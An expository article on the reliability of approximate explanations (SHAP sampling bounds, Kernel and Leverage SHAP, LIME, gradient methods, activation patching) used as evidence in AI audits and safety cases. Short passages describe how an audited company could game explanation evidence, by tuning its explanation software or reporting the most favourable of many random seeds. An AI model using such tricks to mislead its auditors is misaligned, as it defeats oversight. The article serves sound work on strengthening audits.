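# Whether cheap approximate explanations can be trusted in AI safety audits

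## What an exact explanation costs and what auditors compute instead

In an AI audit, a qualified outsider checks whether a company's claims about its AI system are true and whether the system and the company meet the standards that apply to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading developers, describes audits as a systematic process based on evidence from the organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

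Auditors may need to explain why a system gave a particular output, such as why a credit model turned down an applicant, or which parts of a language model and which training documents led to an answer. The explanation is usually a list of attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature, internal component or training example contributed to the output. A feature is a single input, such as an applicant's income or one word of a document. An exact attribution is computed in full from its definition. This often takes far too much computation, so auditors compute an approximation that takes less and treat it as if it were exact.

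Explanations can also be used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The objective in its sketch is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

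Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely on a developer finding no problems at deployment, whereas an aircraft maker has to justify its design decisions from the start. Explanations can add evidence beyond tests that found no problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, alongside test results, expert judgement and field data.

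Sometimes the auditor wants evidence that a feature matters to a model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A rough explanation is good enough here, because anyone can check whether the classifier relies on these words by deleting them and running it again.

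Evidence that something does not matter is harder to get. An auditor who wants to report that a hiring model ignores ethnicity needs an attribution that is both small and accurate. A false negative is a feature or component that matters but that the explanation reports as unimportant. Safety cases are vulnerable to false negatives because, on Buhl and colleagues' account, the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, which often requires showing that some danger is absent. A wrongly flagged feature leads to one follow-up test, but nobody follows up on the feature at the bottom of the list.

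### The Shapley value

To say how much income contributed to a credit score, an auditor has to say what the score would have been without income, and that depends on what else is missing. The most widely used way out comes from game theory. Call a subset of features that keep their real values, while the auditor treats the others as absent, a coalition. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so something has to fill the gaps. The records that supply the filler values are the background data. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's average score when the coalition *S* is present and background data fill the rest. The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of *d* features that make up the set *N*, is

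$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the score when feature *i* is added to the coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

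*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this formula into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP, which now covers a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers plus a starting value for "no features known" sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

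A toy credit model illustrates the formula. Its score is 0.2*a* + 0.3*bc*, where *a* is 1 if the applicant has never missed a payment, *b* is 1 if the applicant has savings, and *c* is 1 if the bank has verified them, so savings count only when verified. The applicant has *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and scores 0.5. The background data are a single baseline record with all three at 0, which scores 0.

The four coalitions without *b* are the empty one, {*a*}, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding *b* changes nothing in the two coalitions without *c* and adds 0.3 in the two with it. The Shapley value of *b* is therefore 0.3 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.15. By symmetry *c* also has a value of 0.15, while *a* has a value of 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every coalition. The three values sum to 0.5, which matches the difference in value between the full coalition and the empty one.

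### The bill for exactness

Three features have eight coalitions, and *d* features have 2<sup>*d*</sup>, so ten features have 1,024, twenty have about a million, and thirty have about a billion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact computation at around twenty features. Each coalition also needs more than one run of the model, because *v*(*S*) is an average over the background data.

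In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 predictions on a real credit dataset with only ten features. For each prediction, they used up to 1,024 coalitions, which is every possible coalition of ten features. They reduced the computation by using 100 background records instead of the whole training set. The model still had to score roughly 920 million filled-in applicants, which took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

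Exact explanations take little computation for some models. If a model is additive, meaning that its score is a sum of terms with one feature in each, then adding a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever other features are present, so it is enough to compute the change for one coalition. For a linear model with weight *w* on a feature, Lundberg and Lee show that the feature's Shapley value is *w* times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, provided that the features are independent.

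Decision trees are nearly as convenient. A path through a tree of depth six tests at most six features, so an algorithm can skip most of the coalitions. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm, takes on the order of *TLD*² steps for *T* trees with *L* leaves each and depth *D*. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and depth six, that is roughly two million steps, however many features the dataset has. Fifty features would have about 10<sup>15</sup> coalitions. An auditor of a tree-based credit model therefore has little reason to sample coalitions. However, Sarpong and Commey warn that TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently and give different results when features are correlated.

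Large language models have no such structure to exploit. The standard exact measurement there is activation patching, which means replacing one internal component's activity with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, walk through a typical case:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activity.
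2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component with the saved value.
3. See how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Step 4 takes the most computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Each activation needs its own run, so at a thousand runs per second, one pair of prompts would take a month.

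Patching provides less information than a Shapley value. It changes one component at a time and leaves the rest alone, so the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of components, not exponentially. In the credit example, the equivalent is to set each feature to its baseline value in turn and record how much the score drops. The score drops by 0.2 when *a* is removed and by 0.3 when either *b* or *c* is removed, so the three attributions add up to 0.8 even though the score is 0.5.

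That test finds *b* and *c*, but it would miss both if either feature alone were enough to earn the 0.3. Removing one would change nothing, because the other would still earn the 0.3, so both would get zero. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. Overwriting healthy components one by one finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate, while restoring components one by one in a corrupted run does the reverse. They say both structures can occur in real language models, for instance as redundant backup components. So "exact" in this field means that the effect of changing one component at a time is measured exactly, and such a measurement can still miss a component's role.

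Attributing a model's behaviour to individual training examples takes the most computation of all. The standard measure of an example's influence is how much the model's behaviour would change if that example had been left out of training, and measuring this exactly requires retraining the model once per example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored samples of five million training sentences for small language models. Exact scores would have required five million more training runs.

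### Three shortcuts

**Sampling.** The Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the features, so an auditor can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of them. For each sampled ordering, the auditor starts from the baseline record, switches the features one by one to the applicant's values, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the model's output. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

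In the credit example, *b* receives 0.3 if *c* comes before it in the ordering and nothing otherwise, so a single ordering assigns the whole 0.3 to one of the two features. With four random orderings, there is still a one-in-sixteen chance that *b* receives zero. The difference between the estimate and the exact value is called the sampling error, and with a hundred orderings it is typically about 0.015.

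Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, samples coalitions instead of orderings. It fits a linear regression that predicts the model's score from which features are present, with heavy weights on coalitions that are almost empty or almost full. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the coefficients of a regression on every coalition are exactly the Shapley values. A regression on a sample of coalitions estimates those values, and in their experiments it needed fewer runs of the model than direct sampling for similar accuracy.

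**Fitting a surrogate.** A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the audited one, either everywhere or near one input, and that the auditor reads in its place. The best-known recipe is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. To explain one prediction it

1. makes many altered copies of the input with random parts missing (words deleted from a text, patches greyed out in an image);
2. asks the audited model to score each copy;
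3. gives each copy a weight that falls off with its distance from the original;
4. picks a handful of features and fits a linear model on them to the weighted scores.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The method needs no access to the internals of the model being explained. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

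The problem is that steps 3 and 4 require choices that an auditor can't derive from the audited model. Suppose that in the credit example the surrogate sees all eight coalitions and each missing feature halves a coalition's weight. The best linear fit then gives *a*, *b* and *c* a coefficient of 0.2 each. With equal weights, *b* and *c* would get 0.15. If the auditor asks for only two features, the surrogate has to omit one of the three, which guarantees a false negative. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. LIME can at least estimate it by checking how well the surrogate predicts the scores of the altered copies.

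**Linearising with gradients.** A model's gradient at a particular point is the list of slopes of its output, one for each input feature. For a neural network, a single backward pass, which runs from the output back to the inputs, computes all the slopes at once. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the feature's real value and its baseline value gives an estimate of that feature's effect. Estimating every feature's effect this way takes about as much computation as estimating one.

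Attribution patching applies this to internal components. It uses gradients to make a fast linear estimate of what activation patching would show. Exact patching takes a separate intervention for each component on each prompt, while one backward pass estimates all their effects (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, compared with the billions of runs above.

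Influence functions do the same for training examples. They estimate how leaving out an example would change an output by combining the example's gradient, the output's gradient, and a correction for the curvature of the training loss. The exact correction takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers approximate it too.

A slope describes the model only near the point where it is measured. In the credit example, the slope with respect to *b* is 0.3*c*, which is zero at the baseline because *c* is 0 there. The linear estimate for *b* is therefore zero, and so is the estimate for *c*, by the same argument. An auditor who took the slopes at the baseline would report that savings and their verification play no part in the decision, although they supply 0.3 of a total of 0.5. Taking the slopes at the applicant instead gives 0.3 each. Kramár and colleagues found the same mechanism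 inside language models, where the function that follows a component can be nearly flat at the component's current value. The slope is then close to zero even though replacing the component outright would change the output.

Integrated Gradients, a related but more careful method, averages the slopes at many points (typically 20 to 300) along the straight line from the baseline to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of it for internal components, because exact patching needs a separate run for each one. In the credit example, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Shapley values. This is partly luck, because if the score contained *b*²*c* instead of *bc*, the Shapley values would stay at 0.15 each, but Integrated Gradients would give 0.2 to *b* and 0.1 to *c*.

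| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Remove one feature at a time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Linear surrogate, weight halved per missing feature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Slopes at the baseline | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Slopes at the applicant | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, and each row gives the right answer to some question about the model. The auditor has to know which question that is and how accurate the answer is.

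### Three questions for any cheap explanation

*How large is the sampling error?* This is the easiest of the three questions to address, because auditors can reduce the error by taking more samples and can bound it mathematically. An auditor could ask for an error guarantee, which states that, under named assumptions, the explanation's error is below a given size, either with certainty or with a given probability.

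Specification error is the gap between the quantity someone computed and the one the audit question needs, and taking more samples doesn't reduce it. If the baseline applicant is changed to one who has unverified savings, the exact Shapley value of *b* drops from 0.15 to 0 and that of *c* rises to 0.3, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Hwang and colleagues make the general point that the choice of background records is part of what SHAP computes, so two analysts with different records may be estimating different things. One of the coalitions in the toy example even describes an impossible applicant, who has no savings but whose savings the bank has verified, and the exact calculation counts it like any other.

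Auditors often receive explanations from the company under audit instead of running the method themselves, so they must also consider whether the company is honest. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine a firm that uses a model to screen job applications and wants to look fair. The firm controls both the model and the explanation software, so it can tune what the explanations show. Because of this risk, the higher assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* aim to rule out deception as well as error.

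## What mathematics guarantees about sampled explanations

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without visiting every coalition, so other models might allow a similar shortcut. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out which ones do. They proved that if the features are independent, computing a prediction's Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. The Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the average output, so the average is easy to calculate from them. To get the Shapley values from averages, they compute the average output under a series of altered feature distributions and solve a system of linear equations.

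Average outputs are easy to compute for linear models, decision trees and forests. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units and even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in wide use. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem could also be used to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists expect to find one. Logistic regression is hard only if the auditor wants to explain the predicted probability. Its log-odds are a linear function of the features, so exact values on that scale take one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

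Correlated features make SHAP values harder to compute. In conditional SHAP, the absent features follow their distribution given the values of the features that are present. These values are hard to compute even for a model that returns one of its inputs. The problem stays #P-hard when the distribution is just a table of records, although averaging a model's output over the same table takes a single pass. The conditional version of TreeSHAP therefore cannot be both fast and exact without a breakthrough that would make every #P problem easy.

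These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, and exact explanations are still practical to compute for a neural network with ten features. For larger networks, an auditor can give up exactness and use sampling. The computation required then depends mostly on how much error they can accept.

### How many orderings are enough

Suppose that a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. In each random ordering, adding feature *i* changes the output by some amount between −1 and 1, and the average change over all orderings is the Shapley value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded draws can stray from its true mean. Here the draws have a range of width 2, so after *m* orderings the estimate satisfies

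$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge e\bigr)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\frac{2me^2}{2^2}\right)=2\exp\left(-\frac{me^2}{2}\right)$$

where *e* is the error the auditor can accept. Usually the auditor wants all *d* attributions to be right at once. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so keeping the total below δ takes

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{e^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

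orderings. For 20 features at 95% joint confidence, that is about 5,350 orderings for an error of 0.05 and about 133,700 for an error of 0.01.

Each ordering of 20 features passes through 19 coalitions, not counting the empty and full ones, which all orderings share. The two guarantees therefore take about 102,000 and 2.5 million coalition evaluations. But 20 features have only 1,048,576 coalitions, so an auditor who needs a guaranteed error of 0.01 can compute the exact values with fewer evaluations than sampling would take. Sampling is more useful with more features. With 50, a guaranteed error of 0.05 takes about 6,100 orderings, or 298,000 coalition evaluations, compared with about 10<sup>15</sup> for the exact values.

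Evaluating each coalition on 100 background records would turn 102,000 evaluations into about ten million runs of the model. Drawing one background record at random for each ordering instead keeps the total at about 102,000 runs. The changes still lie between −1 and 1 and still average out to the Shapley value, so the same bound holds.

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra orderings, because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm. Extending the guarantee to cover 1,000 applicants at once (20,000 attributions) only roughly doubles the number of orderings per applicant, from 5,350 to about 10,900.

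The bound is also pessimistic, because it allows for a model in which any feature could swing the output across the whole scale. In the credit example, a hundred orderings give a typical error of 0.015 for savings (*b*), but Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees an error below 0.27 at 95% confidence. An auditor can get a much tighter figure by estimating the spread from the sample. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that the errors of Kernel SHAP approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, and derived its covariance matrix. In a four-feature example repeated 1,000 times, their formula matched the observed spread with as few as 256 sampled coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) uses such estimates in a sampler that reports a standard error for each feature. The sampler keeps drawing coalitions until the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction of the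 gap between the highest and lowest attribution.

Intervals based on the standard error can fail on rare effects. For example, a feature that changes the output from 0 to 1 in one ordering out of fifty and does nothing in the rest has a Shapley value of 0.02. A sample of a hundred orderings misses this effect 13% of the time, and then both the estimate and its standard error are zero. Hoeffding's bound still holds, which is a reason to use it, despite the extra samples it needs, when the claim is that a feature does not matter.

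### Fewer evaluations through regression

Averaging over orderings wastes information, because each evaluation only contributes to the two features next to it in the ordering. Kernel SHAP uses every evaluation for every feature. It looks for the numbers φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>*d*</sub> that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

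subject to the condition that they sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). In words, it looks for the additive model that best reproduces the scores of all coalitions. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature weighs 48,620 times as much as a coalition of ten.

For years nobody had proved how accurate the regression is when it uses only a sample of coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024) did so for a modified method, Leverage SHAP, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. A leverage score measures how much one row of data can influence a regression, and statisticians already knew that sampling rows in proportion to these scores gives nearly optimal fits. Computing the scores for 2<sup>*d*</sup> rows would normally defeat the purpose of sampling, but Musco and Witter found that a coalition's score is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. The sampler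 therefore picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size, whereas Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large coalitions.

With this change, on the order of *d* log(*d*/δ) + *d*/(εδ) evaluations are enough, with probability 1 − δ, to bring the regression's total squared misfit within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. The squared error of the Shapley values is then at most εγ times their sum of squares. The factor γ is larger when the best additive model fits worse or the Shapley values are closer to one another. On four small datasets, γ was below 1 for at least three-quarters of the predictions. In the credit example it is 27, because the three values (0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) are almost equal. An auditor can't compute γ without evaluating every coalition, and so can't use this guarantee to determine in advance how many model runs are needed.

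Musco and Witter also measured the gain on eight datasets, using tree models because TreeSHAP can compute their exact Shapley values. Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP library, or about 30% less error in the attributions. The released code differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem because it fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it. Anyone relying on an error guarantee should check that it covers the software they use.

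Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound that an auditor can evaluate. They treat the errors of all features as one vector, which avoids adding up a failure probability for each feature. To keep the length of that vector (the square root of the sum of squared errors) below ε with probability 1 − δ, their sampler needs at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,D^{*}C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

evaluations. *C* is the largest absolute score and *D*\* depends only on the number of features. For Shapley values, *D*\* works out at about 6.2 with 20 features and approaches π² as the number grows. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the Shapley values unchanged and brings *C* down to 0.5. An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence then takes about 182,000 coalitions. That is more than the 102,000 above, but the guarantee is stricter, since it limits the combined error of all 20 features. The feature-by-feature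 argument would need about two million coalitions for the same result.

### Pairing each sample with its opposite

A common technique is to also evaluate the complement of every sampled coalition, or the reverse of every sampled ordering. In the credit example, savings (*b*) contribute 0.3 in one of the two orderings and 0 in the other, so a single pair gives the exact value of 0.15. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single pair gives exact values for every model whose features interact at most two at a time. Paired Kernel SHAP is exact for the same models once it has sampled enough coalitions for the regression to have a unique solution.

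An ordering and its reverse are not enough to give exact Shapley values when three features interact. Suppose the 0.3 also required the applicant to be an existing customer. Each of the three features would then have a Shapley value of 0.1. In any ordering, the last feature gets the whole 0.3, and in the reverse ordering the feature that was originally first gets it. A single pair would therefore give those two features 0.15 each and the middle feature 0, which is a false negative.

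Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. With pairing, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds noise. This separation also explains why paired Kernel SHAP returns the same estimates as a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features, which *PolySHAP* (2026) proves.

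If a value function has no even part, pairing has nothing to remove, and the second evaluation in each pair is wasted. The formulas of Li and colleagues imply that pairing would then double the mean squared error of their own estimator for a given number of evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never increases the variance of Kernel SHAP, but they compared *n* pairs with *n* single coalitions, so the paired version used twice as many evaluations. In practice, the gain from pairing is still large. At every sample size Musco and Witter tested, pairing cut the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

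### Correcting a surrogate instead of trusting it

A surrogate normally introduces an error of unknown size. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, found a way to use one without having to believe it. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so for any surrogate *f*

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

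If *f* is an ensemble of decision trees, the auditor can compute the first term exactly. The auditor estimates the second term from samples, and needs few of them if the surrogate fits well. A poor surrogate means more samples are needed, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

This holds only if the correction uses coalitions that played no part in fitting the surrogate. Witter and colleagues ensure this by cross-fitting. They split the sample into *k* parts, fit *k* surrogates that each leave out one part, and correct each surrogate on the part it left out. They prove that the resulting estimates are right on average. They also prove that with at least *k*²*d*/(εδ) independent samples, the squared error is at most ε times a weighted measure of the worst surrogate's misfit, with probability 1 − δ. Because the number of samples grows with 1/δ, high confidence requires many more samples here than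 in Hoeffding's bound.

With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree-based version had an average squared error 11 times lower than sampling orderings, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. But for datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was itself a random forest, which should be easy to imitate with a tree-based surrogate. The smaller datasets are a fairer test because the models being explained were neural networks, and the results on those datasets were mixed. The error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the Adult dataset but about 50% higher on Real Estate.

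Fumagalli and colleagues compared many estimators at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, uses a tree surrogate to find the important interactions and then fits only the odd part of the value function. The table shows mean squared errors from three of their eight benchmarks.

| Estimator | Cancer, 30 features (millionths) | NHANES, 79 features (millionths) | Crime, 101 features |
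|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orderings | 110 | 3,500 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 32 | 620 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate, uncorrected | 420 | 700 | 5.3 |
| Surrogate, corrected | 300 | 240 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.2 | 58 | 0.13 |

The correction helps on all three datasets, although on Cancer even the corrected surrogate does worse than plain sampling. Without the correction, a surrogate's error may never reach zero, however many coalitions the auditor evaluates, a weakness that can't be seen in the table.

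### Absolute error, relative error and ranking

OddSHAP's errors of 0.13 on Crime and 0.000058 on NHANES can't be meaningfully compared, because the models' outputs have different scales. A guarantee on absolute error is useful only to someone who knows how large an attribution must be to matter. If an auditor decides that an effect of ethnicity below 0.05 on a hiring score is tolerable, an estimate of 0.01 with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.02 shows that the Shapley value is below that limit, though not that it is zero.

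A relative guarantee, under which each estimate is within, for example, 10% of the true value, would avoid the problem of scale, but no efficient method can provide one for every model. Musco and Witter show this with a value function that is zero for every coalition, except possibly one. If the exception exists, the members of that coalition have non-zero Shapley values, and otherwise all the values are zero. A method with a relative guarantee has to distinguish these cases, and with only black-box access that can mean checking all 2<sup>*d*</sup> coalitions of *d* features. With 20 features, and a score of 1 for a single coalition of ten, each member's value is 1/1,847,560. An estimate of zero would then have a tiny absolute error but a relative error of 100%.

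Some guarantees limit error relative to the explanation as a whole, not to each attribution. The bound for Leverage SHAP limits the length of the error vector relative to the length of the vector of Shapley values. If income has an attribution of 0.5, ethnicity has 0.01 and the rest are negligible, a 5% error allows a deviation of 0.025, so the estimate for ethnicity could be zero or negative.

How reliably sampling ranks two features depends on the gap *g* between their Shapley values. Within one ordering, the difference between the two features' changes lies between −2 and 2, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order after *m* sampled orderings is at most exp(−*mg*²/8). Guaranteeing a chance below 5% with this bound takes about 24/*g*² orderings: 9,600 for a gap of 0.05, 240,000 for 0.01 and 24 million for 0.001.

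As before, the actual spread can be much smaller than the worst case. In the credit example, about 25 unpaired orderings are enough to place payment history (*a*, 0.2) above savings (*b*, 0.15) with roughly 95% confidence. Savings and verification tie, so no number of orderings can establish a ranking between them. Most samples will still place one above the other, which is one reason reruns of the same explanation can disagree.

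Separate error bars for two features aren't enough to rank them either. Whenever savings get the 0.3, verification gets nothing, so their errors always have opposite signs. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 per ordering, but treating them as independent gives 0.21. The covariance matrix from Mayer and Wüthrich gives the right figure. A cruder method needs only the joint absolute guarantee. If every error is below *e*, any two features whose estimates differ by more than 2*e* are in the right order, and the auditor should report the order of any other pair as unresolved.

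### When the true values are tiny

A guarantee on absolute error can be worthless when there are many contributors. The Shapley values of a probability sum to at most 1, so in a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average attribution is at most 0.001. An error of 0.05, which seemed strict for a credit model with 20 features, would be far larger than nearly all of them.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast the values shrink when the contributors are owners of training data and the score is the performance of the trained model. They fix one owner's dataset and add more and more owners around it. With *I* owners in total, the Shapley value of the fixed one is approximately

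$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{\ln I}{I}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the size of the owner's dataset, *n̄* is the average size, and *c<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the data differ from everyone else's in a direction that affects performance. For 1,000 owners, ln *I*/*I* is about 0.007. If the factor in front of it is 1, a program that returned zero without looking at the data would come within 0.01 of the right answer.

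An approximation is useful only if its error shrinks faster than ln *I*/*I*. Tamine and colleagues show that sampling orderings achieves this if the number of orderings is much larger than *I*²/ln²*I*, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners and about five billion for a million. For a single owner, each ordering takes two evaluations, and each evaluation may require training a model. That many orderings is sufficient but not always necessary. In a synthetic test with up to 3,500 owners, sampling converged faster than the worst-case analysis predicted. The result also depends on the owners being independent draws from one population and on performance varying smoothly with the distribution of the data. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that models with complex training procedures may not satisfy the smoothness assumption.

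### What the bounds take for granted

Every bound in this section concerns the distance between an estimate and the exact Shapley value of one particular value function. None of them therefore limits the specification error, which comes from the choice of value function. Mayer and Wüthrich state explicitly that they take the value function as given and do not address how to choose it.

The bounds also treat the background data as fixed, so with 100 background records they cover only the Shapley values for those records. An auditor who wants the values for the population the records came from has to allow for a second error, from sampling the records. For a model that relies on a single feature and returns only 0 or 1, the standard error from this sampling can reach 0.05, and evaluating more coalitions on the same records won't reduce it.

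The probabilities also hold only if the draws are random and independent, the sample size doesn't depend on how the results look, and the report gives the first run rather than the best one. If an interval misses the true value 5% of the time, someone who reruns the estimate with 20 different random seeds has a 64% chance of getting at least one miss, and can give that one to the auditor. Unless the auditor chose the seed, they can't tell this file from an honest one, because both show the same sample size and stated confidence.

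## What more sampling cannot fix

An explanation can still mislead when the auditor chooses the random seed or has enough computing power to evaluate every coalition, so that sampling is no longer a problem. This can happen even with models small enough to check by hand.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic use a strict test of whether a feature matters to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any member is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this definition to argue that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant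 ones.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the full calculation for a classifier that Marques-Silva and Huang had studied earlier. It has three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always class 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is class 0 except for two inputs, both of which have feature 3 at 0 or 1. The one with feature 2 at 0 gives class 4, and the one with feature 2 at 1 gives class 7.

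The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), which gives class 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this, so it is the only relevant feature. With all 12 inputs equally likely, the average outputs are as follows.

| Coalition | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Leaving out the terms that are zero, the Shapley values are

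$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac53\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=0$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac53-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac53\right)=-\tfrac12$$

Feature 1 alone settles the prediction, but its attribution is zero. Fixing it at 1 lowers the average prediction while classes 4 and 7 are still possible and raises it once feature 3 has ruled them out, and the two effects cancel. Feature 3 gets the largest attribution because its value of 2 excludes classes 4 and 7, even though feature 1 already excludes them, since they can only occur when it is 0.

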